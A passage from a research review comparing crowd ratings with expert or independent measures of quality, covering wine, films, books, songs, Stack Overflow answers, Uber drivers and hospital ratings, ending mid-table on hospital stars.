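Film experts seem to agree more with one another. Simonton (2004), in *Film awards as indicators of cinematic creativity and achievement*, found strong agreement among seven organisations, including the Academy that awards the Oscars, across 1,132 films that had received at least one award or nomination from them. Some of this agreement may be imitation, because the organisations can see one another's choices. Even independent agreement would show only that experts share a standard, and the public may reasonably have a different one.

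### Vivino users and wine critics

*Crowdsourcing the assessment of wine quality* (Kopsacheilis, Analytis and colleagues, 2024) compared average Vivino ratings with scores from six individual critics and two publications, Decanter and the Wine Advocate. It used 39,035 Vivino ratings of 371 red Bordeaux wines from 41 châteaux, with vintages from 2004 to 2016.

The Vivino average had a mean correlation of 0.40 with the eight professional sources, ranging from 0.16 for Decanter to 0.50 for the Wine Advocate. We calculate from the published figures that the professionals' correlations with one another averaged 0.57, but these also varied a lot. The critic Tim Atkin and the Wine Advocate correlated at only 0.25, and seven of the eight professional sources correlated more strongly than that with Vivino.

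These figures compare Vivino with one critic at a time, so they include each critic's noise. We can estimate how well Vivino would match several critics' joint opinion. If critics correlate at ρ with one another, a rater who correlates at r with single critics will correlate with the average of k critics at

r/√((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k)

| Comparison | Correlation | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Vivino and one critic | 0.40 | 63% |
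| One critic and another | 0.57 | 69% |
| Vivino and the average of seven critics | 0.50 | 67% |
| One critic and the average of the other seven | 0.72 | 76% |

The lower two rows are approximate because not every critic scored every wine. They suggest that Vivino's users rank about two in three pairs of wines in the same order as the critics' combined opinion, while a typical critic does so for about three in four. Noise among critics explains some of Vivino's disagreement with them, but a clear gap remains.

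The sample probably makes Vivino look worse than it is, because it covers only well-known Bordeaux wines. Comparing only items of similar quality lowers the correlation, as with the helmets, and adding cheap supermarket wine would probably raise it. It was also easier for the critics to agree with one another than with Vivino's users, because they scored the wines at spring tastings, six to eight months old and still in the barrel. Vivino's users drank them from the bottle, typically about seven years after the harvest.

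Agreement with critics might show only that both groups follow the same fashions, so the researchers also tested the ratings against the weather. Warm summers help grapes ripen in Bordeaux, and rain in August can rot them. The researchers compared different vintages from the same château, so a famous name could not explain the result.

Vivino ratings and critics' scores varied with the weather in similar ways. Around the average temperature, an extra degree between April and August was associated with a rise of 0.63 standard deviations in Vivino ratings and 0.83 in critics' scores. August rain and a hot September lowered both. The researchers see the effect of September heat as possible early evidence of harm from global warming. Rain in the preceding winter had a clear positive effect only on critics' scores. The weather and a general trend over the years together explained about 40% of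 the variation between vintages in Vivino ratings and just over 60% in critics' scores.

This is better evidence than agreement alone, but it has two weaknesses. It covers only thirteen summers, and raters can see the vintage on the label. Vivino users and the critic Jeff Leve both put 2005 first and 2013 last, and many wine drinkers already know those reputations. Somebody who has read that 2013 was a disaster may give it fewer stars even if they can't taste the effects of that year's rain. A tasting in which nobody knew the vintage would separate the effect of reputation from the effect of weather on taste.

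### Drinking a wine too young

Kopsacheilis and colleagues suggest that the two groups are partly judging different things. Red Bordeaux often tastes harsh when young and improves for years, so critics try to predict how good it will become, while Vivino users rate how it tastes when they drink it. In all thirteen vintages, Vivino ratings were higher when people drank the wine later. Vivino users also rated recent vintages slightly lower than older ones, whereas critics rated them higher.

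To check that critics allow for a wine's ageing, the researchers cite a Global Wine Score team analysis of how critics later revised their scores. If critics had ignored the wine's potential, their scores should have risen as it matured, but on average they stayed level or fell slightly.

The ageing explanation looks sound, although general rating inflation on Vivino could also make scores rise with a wine's age, because within one vintage the reviews of older wine are also more recent. Inflation can't explain why recent vintages scored lower, since people reviewed them later on average, which should have raised their scores. It is unknown how much of the gap between Vivino and the critics ageing explains. Recalculating the correlations using only Vivino reviews of mature bottles would be one way to find out.

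Kopsacheilis and colleagues recommend using critics' scores to buy wine as an investment and Vivino ratings to choose a bottle for dinner that night. Disagreement between the two is then useful information, since a wine with high critics' scores and middling Vivino ratings may need more time to age.

### What the public likes and what it watches

Earlier research on popular culture had usually found a correlation below 0.35 between experts' judgements and popularity. Holbrook and Addis (2007), in *Taste versus the Market*, argue that such comparisons leave out ordinary people's judgement of quality. For 219 films from the year 2000, they collected critics' average scores from the review site Rotten Tomatoes and users' average ratings, on a ten-point scale from "awful" to "excellent", from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). They measured popular appeal by the number of people who voted on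 each film over the next couple of years.

Critics' scores for the films correlated at 0.92 with the public's ratings, which means the two would put a pair of films in the same order about 87% of the time. Critics' scores correlated at only 0.25 with the number of voters, which corresponds to 58% agreement. The films that critics and the public both admired were therefore not always the ones that many people watched.

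Marketing explains some of the difference. Films that opened on many screens and earned a lot of money attracted more voters, with a correlation of 0.60, but received somewhat lower scores from both critics and the public. When Holbrook and Addis held commercial success constant, the correlation between critics' scores and the number of voters rose from 0.25 to 0.47. A count of viewers, buyers or downloads reflects advertising and availability as well as approval, so it can differ from critics' scores even when viewers agree with the critics.

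Several features of the comparison favoured a correlation as high as 0.92. The films averaged about 79 reviews and 5,800 votes each, enough to remove most of the noise, and a year's releases range from excellent to dreadful. Most reviews appeared when the film opened, so voters could read them before rating it. People who vote on IMDb may also know more about film than most people do, but this seems a minor concern, since Holbrook and Addis cite a correlation of 0.84 between IMDb ratings and those of a nationally representative sample of 1,970 people.

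### Predicting which films last

*Cross-evaluation of metrics to estimate the significance of creative works* (Wasserman, Zeng and Amaral, 2015) uses a benchmark that doesn't depend on reviews, the US Library of Congress's National Film Registry. The registry lists American films that a board considers culturally, historically or aesthetically significant. Films must be at least ten years old to qualify, and the list contained 625 films at the time of the research.

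The researchers tested how well several measures identified these films. They used star ratings from one critic, Roger Ebert, scores from Metacritic, which combines many critics' reviews, and IMDb's average ratings and vote counts. They also counted citations, in which a later film references, spoofs or uses footage from an earlier one. The network contained 42,794 citations among 15,425 American films. "Long-gap" citations are those from films released at least 25 years later.

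For each measure, the table gives a version of pairwise agreement, the chance that a statistical model using only that measure would rank a randomly chosen Registry film above a randomly chosen non-Registry film.

| Measure | Share of films with data | Registry film ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Metacritic score | 13% | 93% |
| IMDb average rating | 96% | 88% |
| Long-gap citations | 100% | 88% |
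| Roger Ebert's rating | 24% | 87% |
| Total citations | 100% | 86% |
| Number of IMDb votes | 96% | 76% |

The public's average rating did about as well as one leading critic, and the number of votes did clearly worse, which fits the difference Holbrook and Addis found. Metacritic's lead is less certain than it looks, because few old films have a Metacritic score, and those that do are often classics that returned to cinemas and received admiring reviews.

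Wasserman and colleagues conclude that citations can do as well as or better than combined expert opinion. This depends on the statistic. The table doesn't show it, but there is some support in how much higher a probability the model gives to Registry films than to other films. The difference was 26 percentage points with long-gap citations, 12 with IMDb ratings and 6 with Metacritic scores. The long-gap figures cover only films released by 1986, so the comparison isn't quite like for like. The citations also come from lists that IMDb users edit, so volunteers helped build this supposedly automatic measure and may have looked harder for references to famous films.

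The Registry is an easier test than it appears from the percentages. Fewer than 4% of the films were in it, so a measure can score well by separating a few outstanding films from thousands of ordinary ones, even if it ranks the ordinary ones poorly. High IMDb ratings may also partly result from a film's status. People who rate a 1940s classic may know its reputation before they watch it, and those who choose to watch it probably like old films.

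A film's significance can take decades to appear. *Willy Wonka & the Chocolate Factory* disappointed at the box office in 1971, and no film cited it in its first four years. It later found an audience through home video and television, and received 52 long-gap citations. Comparing the public's early lack of interest with the views of critics in 1971 would have missed this, because the film had not yet gained its place in the culture.

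### Lower ratings after a book prize

The verdicts of critics and juries can also change the consumer ratings that researchers want to compare them with. In *The Paradox of Publicity*, Kovács and Sharkey studied 64 English-language books on the reader review site Goodreads. Half had won a prestigious prize between 2007 and 2011, and the rest had been shortlisted without winning. After the announcement, the winners attracted more readers, but their ratings fell more steeply than those of the other finalists. According to the newspaper Dawn, the winners lost about a quarter of a star over two years, while the runners-up kept their high ratings.

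The main explanation is that a prize changes who reads the book. Before the prize, most readers choose a novel because they like the author, the subject or that kind of writing. Afterwards, many people read it because it won, so a larger share of its readers have other tastes.

A change in readership can produce the whole drop without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that readers whose taste suits a novel give it 4.2 stars on average and everyone else gives it 3.4. If 90% of its early readers belong to the first group, the early average is 4.12. If the prize brings in a wider audience and only 60% of the new readers belong to that group, their average is 3.88, about a quarter of a star lower.

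Literary juries don't choose winners by their Goodreads averages, so a drop in winners' ratings after the prize is less likely to be the end of a lucky run than a drop after a host earns Airbnb's Superhost badge. Shortlisted books are a useful comparison because a jury thought highly of them too, and *Reading into reviews*, in University of Chicago Magazine, reports that their ratings stayed "fairly consistent".

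Higher expectations are harder to rule out as a reason ratings fall after a book wins a prize. A reader who would have enjoyed a novel found by chance may expect a masterpiece after seeing a prize sticker on the cover. Researchers could test this by following readers who had previously liked similar books. If they also rated the winner lower after the prize than before it, higher expectations or a reaction against the book's fame would have to explain at least part of the drop.

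A prizewinning novel's average rating probably understates how much someone who already likes that kind of novel would enjoy it. If experts' praise attracts readers whose tastes don't suit a book, ratings made after the praise will make the public seem to disagree with the experts more than it otherwise would. Commercial success may likewise attract viewers whose tastes don't suit a film. More widely seen films had slightly lower ratings, although this may also be because studios spend heavily on promoting mediocre films.

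### The same songs in separate markets

A crowd's choices can also differ from its members' own tastes when people follow one another. To measure this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts created a website with 48 songs by little-known bands for *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They ran two experiments with 14,341 participants in total, most of them from a website for teenagers and young adults. Participants chose songs from a list, rated each one from one to five stars while it played, and could then download it.

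In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,400 people to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the others among eight groups of about 700, whose members could also see how often earlier participants in their own group had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, and each song's popularity developed separately in each of the eight groups.

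The experiment measured a song's quality by how often the young people in the independent group, who couldn't see what others had chosen, downloaded it. This measure is narrow, but it lets the experiment isolate the effect of copying by comparing similar people with and without the download counts. Downloads were also a reasonable sign of liking, since a song's average rating had a correlation of 0.87 with the likelihood that people who heard it would download it.

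In all eight groups that could see download counts, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than in the independent group, and different songs became hits in different groups. Chance alone would produce some differences between any two groups of 700 people, so the researchers repeatedly split the independent group in half at random and compared the halves. The eight groups differed from one another by more than those halves did.

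In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in an order unrelated to their download counts. In the second, the eight groups saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top, and the results became more unequal and more unpredictable. Sorting made popularity more visible but also gave popular songs a better position on the screen, so the experiment can't separate these two effects. The proportion of female participants also rose from 36% in the first experiment to 74% in the second, so the comparison between the experiments is weaker than the comparisons within each one.

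A simple model, which isn't part of the experiment, shows why early luck can last. Suppose each downloader copies the crowd with probability w, picking songs in proportion to their current downloads, and otherwise follows their own taste. If a song is ahead of its true share after n₀ downloads, the fraction of that lead that remains on average after n downloads is approximately

(n₀/n)^(1 − w)

A song that deserves 2% of downloads might happen to get three of the first ten. In the first experiment, each of the eight groups made about 830 downloads. After that many, the song's expected share would have fallen to 2.3% if nobody copied other people's choices, but only to 5% if half did and about 14% if 80% did.

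### The best, the worst and the middle

Salganik and colleagues found that the songs the independent group liked best rarely did badly in the other groups, and the ones it liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank, while the best songs varied most in their share of downloads, since they could be modest successes or huge hits.

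The model may explain why the extremes were more stable. People who follow their own taste keep choosing a very good song even when its download count is low, so it has repeated chances to recover. A very bad song can get a lucky start, but few people who hear it will download it. Songs in the middle are less stable because a small lead in downloads can outweigh a small difference in appeal.

Some of the confusion among middle-ranked songs would exist even if listeners did not copy each other. If two songs deserve 2.0% and 2.2% of downloads, the independent group in the first experiment, which made 1,578 downloads, should give them about 32 and 35. If each download is a separate choice, chance alone would put the better song behind or level about a third of the time. "Quality" was itself a rough measure for these songs, and their exact order hardly mattered to a listener.

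High popularity is therefore fairly good evidence that a song isn't terrible, but weak evidence that it is better than another decent song. The percentages could be quite different in a real market. Participants had only 48 songs to choose from, and Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger where advertising, critics and the media also play a part. Visible scores can have a similar effect on written comments, which other researchers have tested by adding upvotes at random.

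### Separating errors from different tastes

Asking similar groups of people two different questions can show how much of the disagreement between critics and the public comes from the standards they use. Holbrook and Addis describe an earlier experiment with 200 recorded performances of the song "My Funny Valentine". Trained musicians and one sample of non-expert students judged how excellent each performance was, while another sample of students judged how enjoyable it was.

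The musicians' scores correlated at 0.55 with the students' judgements of excellence (68% pairwise agreement) but at only 0.37 with the other students' enjoyment (62%). Part of the gap therefore comes from the question asked, since students could recognise some of what the musicians admired without enjoying it equally. IMDb's scale also asks about excellence, which may help explain why its ratings matched critics so closely. The remaining disagreement about excellence could come from the students' lack of training, from noise, or from musicians caring about technical skill that other listeners have no reason to value.

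We can also calculate from the published coefficients that the musicians' scores added almost nothing to a prediction of enjoyment once the students' judgements of excellence were known. For someone who just wants to enjoy the music, ordinary listeners would be at least as good a guide as professionals.

The music market gives clearer evidence of error because it doesn't rely on critics or require us to decide whose taste is better. If a song is a hit in one group and a failure in another, at least one result is a poor guide to what similar listeners would choose for themselves. Hiding the download counts until people have chosen would reduce this error, but collecting more downloads under the same conditions might only preserve the early leader's advantage.

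Drinkers and critics can disagree about a wine without either being wrong, because they may be judging it at different ages. A drinker may be right to give a harsh three-year-old Bordeaux two stars for how it tastes now, and a critic may be right to give it 95 points for how it will taste in 2040. Averaging the two scores would not help someone choose a wine to drink tonight or one to store for years.

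## Stack Overflow answers that were accepted or upvoted but obsolete or wrong

Programming advice is easier to check than wine or music. A researcher can run the code, compare it with the official documentation or search it for known security mistakes without looking at the votes it received. Stack Overflow is therefore a good place to test whether a community approves of correct answers. But each check covers only part of an answer's quality. Secure code may not solve the problem in the question, and an answer with outdated code may still explain an idea well.

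### Votes, acceptance and the order of answers

An answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and many scores are based on very few votes. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) covers 23 million votes on five million questions and answers from 250 communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. Posts averaged fewer than five votes each, and 22% of the answers on technical sites had none.

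Until September 2021, Stack Overflow pinned the accepted answer to the top of the page, whatever its score. Askers typically accept an answer within a day, according to evidence cited in *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers* (2021), so they often choose before many other people have voted.

Askers and voters usually seem to prefer the same answer. *How Do Java Developers Reuse StackOverflow Answers in Their GitHub Projects?* (2023) cites a finding by Gantayat and co-authors that the accepted answer had the highest score in 81% of threads. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) reports another finding by the same researchers: once an asker had accepted an answer, later users voted for it over rivals that had previously had similar or higher scores. Some of the 81% therefore comes from voters following the asker.

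### Obsolete answers

Software changes, so an answer that was correct in 2012 may fail today. Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for such answers in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (2019). They searched the comments under answers for the words "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" and "out of date", and left out cases where the same word appeared in the question or an answer, because the whole discussion might then be about old technology. This left 52,177 answers in data from August 2017.

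They checked 669 of these by hand and found 167 false alarms, such as a comment predicting that a feature might become obsolete one day. The search was right about 75% of the time. They then drew more answers until they had 669 that were obsolete, and studied what had happened to them.

In 58.4% of the 52,177 cases, the comment appeared within 24 hours of the answer, so the answer was probably already obsolete when its author posted it. Among the 669 confirmed cases, users later updated the answer in 20.5% and added a new answer in 6.3%. These reactions took 118 days on average.

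All of these percentages, including the 58% that were out of date from the start, are shares of answers that commenters had called obsolete, not of all Stack Overflow answers. The site had about 23 million answers at the time, so the 52,177 flagged answers were roughly 0.2% of the total. Even for Node.js, the topic with the highest rate, commenters had flagged only 0.36% of answers.

The true number of obsolete answers is probably much higher, because this count includes only those where somebody noticed the problem and wrote a comment using one of the four terms. Without relying on comments, Zhang and colleagues also checked 21,591 answers that mentioned an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. Half of these answers mentioned an RFC that a newer one had replaced, and people had updated only 5.7% of those answers. Mentioning an old standard doesn't always make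 an answer wrong, but these results suggest that comments reveal only a small part of the problem.

The 58.4% is less certain than the 20.5% because it includes the false alarms. If a quarter of the 52,177 cases were false, the share of truly obsolete answers that drew a comment on the first day could be from 45% to 78%, depending on when the false alarms appeared. Answers also probably get the most attention on their first day, when the asker and rival answerers are watching. An answer that becomes obsolete six years later may never get a comment, so the share of all obsolete answers that were obsolete from the start could be lower still.

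Askers had accepted 44.1% of the answers that commenters called obsolete. More people may read accepted answers and notice their faults, so this doesn't show that accepted answers go out of date more often. Zhang and colleagues found no case in which the asker moved the acceptance mark to another answer after such a comment, so the mark does not keep up with changes in software.

About 64% of the confirmed obsolete answers still worked for people with older software. One commenter, for example, said that an answer was obsolete from version 3.0.0 of the web framework Rails, but it might be exactly what somebody running an earlier version needed. Which answer is better depends on the user's software version, so one score can't rank the answers correctly for users of both old and new versions.

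### Insecure code with high scores

Security mistakes are harder for voters to spot because insecure code often runs perfectly. Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, extracted 25,855 pieces of Java code that probably used security functions. They used a duplicate detector to select 8,690 pieces that resembled at least one other, then checked each by hand for known mistakes, such as signing data with MD5, which attackers have broken, or letting a program trust any server it contacts. Most of the selected pieces had nothing to do with security. The rest came from 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones, so 45% of those answers were insecure.

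| Sign of approval | Secure answers | Insecure answers | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5 | 14 | 50% |
| Accepted by the asker | 38% | 37% | 50% |
| Average reputation of the author | 18,654 | 14,678 | 53–54% |

The last column is the chance that a secure answer does better than an insecure one, counting ties as half. We calculated it from the published results. The figure for scores has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

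Insecure answers had higher average scores than secure ones, but probably because a few of them were very popular. A test that used only the order of the scores found no difference between the two groups. In this sample, therefore, an answer's score and acceptance gave no useful indication of whether its code was secure or insecure. The author's reputation, which comes mainly from votes on earlier posts, helped only slightly. About a third of the answers by the site's most trusted users were insecure.

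Fischer and colleagues compared answers to different questions, but a programmer usually chooses between answers to the same question. The insecure answers were also on pages with about twice as many views on average, so more people could vote for them. Comparing secure and insecure answers to the same question might show that votes are more useful than these results suggest.

Some insecure answers followed accepted practice when they were written. Researchers discovered several of the weaknesses in 2011 and 2012, after many people had already voted. Those early voters couldn't have known about the weaknesses, but their votes still count towards the score that readers see today.

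The worst category was code for SSL and TLS, the protocols that encrypt connections between programs and servers, where 355 of 505 answers were insecure. A typical asker had a program that failed to connect because it couldn't verify the server's identity. The easiest fix is to turn off verification. The program then connects, so the asker has good reason to be satisfied, but it will now also connect to an impostor. Security is a credence good for this asker, who can't readily judge it even after using the code.

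Fischer and colleagues examined the largest group of near-identical insecure code snippets, which appeared in 32 answers. Askers had accepted 13 of these answers. Only one answer warned readers not to use the code in a finished product, and six others had comments about the danger. The remaining 25 had no warning.

Programmers can also misuse ordinary functions unrelated to security. Fischer and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zhang and co-authors, which found that 31% of the posts it examined misused Java's standard library. On its own, that figure measures how common faulty code was, but not whether voters could recognise it.

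### What a weak detector does to a comparison

Judging thousands of code samples by hand is slow, so many researchers use programs instead. One such program, DICOS, compares the first and latest versions of an answer. It looks for changes in security-related functions, the order in which the code runs, and security terms in the surrounding text. It flags an answer as insecure if it finds at least two of these kinds of change, because such edits suggest that somebody fixed a vulnerability. A flagged answer may therefore already be fixed.

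DICOS, a tool that detects insecure Stack Overflow answers, flagged 1.67% of accepted answers and 1.99% of others, so acceptance seemed to make almost no difference. Its developers reported that 91% of the flagged answers they checked were insecure.

In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) ran DICOS on newer data, checked the flagged answers by hand, and found that only 11% were flagged correctly. DICOS flagged 7.72% of accepted answers and 6.61% of others, so accepted answers looked slightly worse, whereas they had looked slightly better in the older data.

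To see how little this reversal means, suppose that a fraction p of answers are insecure. A detector catches a fraction s of those and wrongly flags a fraction f of the secure ones. The share it flags is

flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p)

When insecure answers are rare, most of the flagged answers can be false alarms even if f is small. A small difference in f between two groups can then look like a difference in security:

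| | Accepted answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Truly insecure | 1% | 1% |
| Insecure answers caught | 87% | 87% |
| Secure answers wrongly flagged | 6.9% | 5.8% |
| Total flagged | 7.7% | 6.6% |

The top three rows are invented, apart from the 87% detection rate, which Jallow and Bugiel reported. These rows reproduce the replication's results almost exactly, including a precision of 11% to 13%, even though the two groups in the example are equally secure. It is realistic to assume that f differs between the groups, because DICOS looks for edits and will raise more false alarms about accepted answers if people edit them more heavily.

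False alarms can also make a real difference look smaller. If 2% of accepted answers and 1% of other answers are insecure, and the detector wrongly flags 6% of secure answers in both groups, it would flag 7.6% of accepted answers and 6.8% of the others. Accepted answers would then appear about 12% more likely to be insecure, when they are actually 100% more likely.

The 87% detection rate may also be too high. Jallow and Bugiel checked 1,788 flagged answers and 596 unflagged ones. About 5% of the unflagged answers were insecure, compared with 11% of the flagged ones, which is a weak separation. DICOS flagged only 2.9% of all the answers it examined, so if 5% is typical of the rest, it misses the great majority of insecure answers. The true detection rate is uncertain because the unflagged answers they checked weren't a random sample.

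Jallow and Bugiel attribute the fall in precision to changes in Stack Overflow's code over time, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When they ran DICOS on the same release of the data that its developers had used, it flagged 26,550 answers instead of the published 12,458. They also had to fix several bugs in the program. Separately, the rates for accepted and other answers are both higher than the overall rate of 2.9%, which is impossible if all three percentages refer to the same set of answers.

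Other automatic checks have different weaknesses. Jallow and Bugiel repeated a study that used ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript against a list of rules. The original researchers had reported that every code sample broke a rule, but 83% of the violations concerned style, such as missing semicolons. In about 45% of the samples, the only violation was that ESLint couldn't read them as valid code, perhaps because people often post fragments and not whole programs. An audit that counted all these answers as bad would be weak evidence of whether voters can recognise good ones.

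The hand-checked security answers and the DICOS comparison both showed little difference between accepted and other answers, but only the hand-checked answers are convincing evidence of this.

### Why scores lag behind quality

Insecure code tends to stay on Stack Overflow. Jallow and Bugiel traced 687 pieces of Java code that earlier researchers had labelled insecure in 2016, and found that only nine had become secure by 2023. If people rarely correct an answer, readers will see better advice first only after its score falls or a better answer overtakes it.

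Scores are slow to show that an answer is outdated because votes accumulate. In a post about outdated answers, Stack Overflow acknowledged that a vote from the day the site opened counted as much as a new one, and that older or popular answers got too few downvotes to offset years of upvotes. Some users who can upvote an outdated answer also can't downvote it, because upvoting requires only 15 reputation points and downvoting requires 125, according to Fischer and colleagues.

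A high score also makes an answer more visible, which brings it more votes. Suppose an old answer leads a better new one by L votes, and the two attract N upvotes a year between them. A fraction v of these come from people who read only the top answer and upvote it. The others read both and upvote the new one. The new answer will take the lead after

L/((1 − 2v) × N) years

if v is less than one half, and never if it is more. With a lead of 300 votes, 100 votes a year and a v of 0.4, the new answer needs 15 years. If 60% of voters read only the top answer, the old one increases its lead every year, even though everyone who compares the two prefers the new one.

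An answer's score may not reflect a flaw that readers know about. *Reading Answers on Stack Overflow Not Enough* gives the example of an accepted answer with a score of 376, where a comment pointing out a flaw had 1,135 upvotes. Anyone who looked only at the score and the acceptance mark would have seen a popular solution and missed the flaw.

### Random upvotes on a news site

Early votes may also affect what later readers think of an answer. Ordinary voting data can't show this, because an answer with many early votes may simply be good. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor therefore added votes at random to comments on a large news site where users could vote them up or down. Their experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*.

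A comment that received an artificial upvote was 32% more likely than an untouched comment to get an upvote from the next person who saw it. If 5% of people would normally have upvoted it, for instance, between 6% and 7% now did. The effect lasted, and the final ratings of these comments were 25% higher on average. Better quality could not explain the difference, because the researchers had chosen the comments at random.

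*Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) describes how Taylor and colleagues investigated the cause of this bias. An upvote might attract different voters or change how the same kinds of people vote. The researchers found little evidence that it attracted different people, but the share of upvotes changed within groups of similar users. Taylor concludes that a change of opinion was at least a significant part of the effect.

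In the experiment, artificial downvotes on comments had no lasting effect overall. They led some people to vote the comments down, but others cancelled this out with upvotes. Those corrections were reasonable because the downvotes were assigned at random. The experiment doesn't show whether readers would also cancel a deserved downvote on an outdated answer. If they did, critical readers would find it even harder to lower the answer's score.

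Readers may copy earlier votes less on programming answers than the overall result suggests. The researchers found that upvotes attracted more upvotes on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about IT, economics, general news or "fun". A programmer who has just run some code needs other people's opinions less than someone judging a political argument does. Splitting the comments by topic left fewer in each group, though, so the study could have missed a modest effect on IT comments. For Stack Overflow, the accumulation of votes and the position of answers on the page are better-supported reasons for stale scores than a change in readers' opinions.

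### Unpinned answers and recent votes

In September 2021, Stack Overflow stopped pinning accepted answers and began sorting all answers by score. Users had been asking for this since 2013. The company said its research supported the change, but its announcement includes no measured effect. If the earlier figure of 81% still held, the accepted answer already had the highest score in most threads, so the change could have put a different answer on top in at most about one in five.

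Some users objected that the asker is the person most likely to have tried the code, while other voters may upvote an answer because it looks convincing. One user proposed a compromise: listing the accepted answer first when two answers had equal scores. This would use the asker's opinion where it adds the most, since a one-vote difference is weak evidence when both answers have only a few votes.

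The company left the accepted answer pinned by default on its other question-and-answer sites but let each community decide whether to unpin it. The mathematics and physics communities chose to unpin it. The puzzle community kept it pinned, which makes sense because people who set puzzles usually know the solution.

Sorting by score relies on many people's votes instead of one person's early choice, but those votes can also be out of date. On 21 June 2022, Stack Overflow added an optional "Trending" order that gives recent votes more weight. It expected this to be more useful for languages that change quickly, such as JavaScript, than for stable ones like C. If an answer has no recent votes, the site uses its ordinary score.

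Discounting old votes removes an older answer's head start, but that answer still gains votes from being listed first. In the earlier example, suppose that the old answer collected its 300 votes evenly over the previous three years, and that every vote now loses half its weight each year. This rate is an illustration, not the site's own formula. If 40% of voters read only the old answer, the new one would overtake it in about two and a half years instead of 15. If 60% do, the old answer also gets most of the recent votes and stays ahead.

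The Trending order also relies on fewer votes, so chance affects it more. It helps only readers who select it, because Stack Overflow kept the ordinary score as the default. The company described it as a result of an experiment, but that doesn't show whether readers who use it find more correct answers. Measuring that would require independently checking the top answers under both orders, for example by running their code on current software.

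### The site in 2026

Newer answers still overtake accepted ones. Stack Overflow (2026) gives a "Populist" badge to whoever wrote an answer that scores more than twice as much as an accepted answer with a score above 10. In February 2026, 21 members earned it. That is a small number for a site with tens of millions of answers, although only large reversals qualify for the badge.

Far fewer people now ask questions on Stack Overflow. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, reports 207,169 new questions in March 2014, 109,120 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 969 in September 2026. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reports that the company's head of community has replied that people are finding its knowledge in new ways and that the knowledge has not disappeared.

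Experienced contributors are leaving too. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were disproportionately likely to withdraw. Reputation was a poor guide to secure code, but experienced users may still be the ones who notice that a method no longer works. Warnings from other users matter because the original answerers pointed out only 24% of the obsolete answers that Zhang and colleagues studied. People who had not previously taken part in the discussion gave 38% of the warnings.

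With fewer visitors, old answers will probably get fewer corrections and new votes, and the Trending order will default to the ordinary score more often. The existing scores could then stay almost fixed while the software keeps changing. They would still influence programmers who search the archive and AI models trained on the votes.

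## Ratings of drivers, doctors, hospitals and teachers

As with programming advice, users of personal services can notice some qualities but not others. A passenger feels a hard stop, while a hospital patient notices a rude nurse but not a poor record on infections. Much of a doctor's work is a credence good, meaning that patients can't judge its quality well even afterwards. If people can rate only what they perceive, ratings should match independent measures better for drivers than for doctors.

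### Uber drivers and the sensors in their phones

*Service Quality in the Gig Economy* (Athey, Castillo and Chandar, 2019) compared riders' ratings with data from drivers' phones for 7.8 million trips on UberX, Uber's main service, in Chicago in early 2017. The phones recorded location and speed every two seconds, and their motion sensors showed whether the driver was handling the phone. Riders rated about 30% of the trips.

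The researchers compared trips by the same driver on similar routes at similar times of the week. Riders gave lower ratings when the driver braked hard, accelerated hard or handled the phone. They preferred a steady, moderate speed and disliked delays.

These effects were real but tiny. An increase of one standard deviation in hard braking lowered the average rating by 0.004 stars, and the same increase in delay lowered it by 0.023. Differences between drivers explained less than 5% of the variation in ratings of single trips, while differences between riders, some of whom rate more generously, explained 30%.

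A single rating therefore gives almost no information about a driver, but the average of many ratings can be reliable. If every driver gets a fair mix of riders and routes, these figures imply a reliability of 0.19 for the average of five ratings, 0.70 for fifty and 0.96 for 500, the number of most recent ratings Uber uses.

A driver's average rating could be reliable and still measure friendliness more than driving. The best evidence that it reflects driving is that the drivers Uber removed for persistently low ratings drove significantly worse than average, according to sensor data reported in Stanford's *How Uber steers its drivers toward better performance* (2025).

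Uber warns drivers when their average falls below 4.6. In the 2019 draft, drivers' ratings rose by 0.11 stars after a warning. They also handled their phones less, but the changes in their driving predicted a rise of only 0.0006 stars. Nearly all the rise in ratings must have come from something the phones didn't record, such as politeness or a cleaner car, or from ratings returning to normal after a run of bad luck. In a randomized experiment, giving drivers a detailed record of their own braking and speed improved their driving, particularly among the worst tenth.

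The draft also found that UberX drivers drove slightly better than licensed taxi drivers on comparable trips. The published version, *Service Quality on Online Platforms*, calls the two groups comparable. Both comparisons use an overall driving score that isn't fully independent of ratings, because the researchers used riders' ratings to weight the sensor measures. The score shows how well people drive by riders' standards, which may not match their crash risk.

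### Hospitals, one dimension at a time

Researchers can test hospital ratings more rigorously because they can compare the same ratings with several kinds of quality. Medicare, the American government's health insurance programme for older people, gives each hospital a star rating that combines dozens of measures. *Wisdom of the Experts Versus Opinions of the Crowd* (Ramasubramanian, 2022) compared these ratings with Google stars for 2,619 hospitals, which averaged 179 Google ratings each.

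The correlation was 0.23, or about 57% pairwise agreement, similar to that between Amazon's stars and Consumer Reports. The table shows the average change in each rating when a hospital scored one unit better on one part of the official assessment and the same on the others.

| Part of the official assessment | Change in Google stars | Change in official stars |
|---|---|---|
| Patient experience | +1.14 | +1.94 |
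| Timely and effective care | +0.49 | +2.25 |
| Mortality | +0.20 | +2.24 |
| Safety of care | +0.05 | +1.99 |
| Readmissions | −0.04 | +2.26 |

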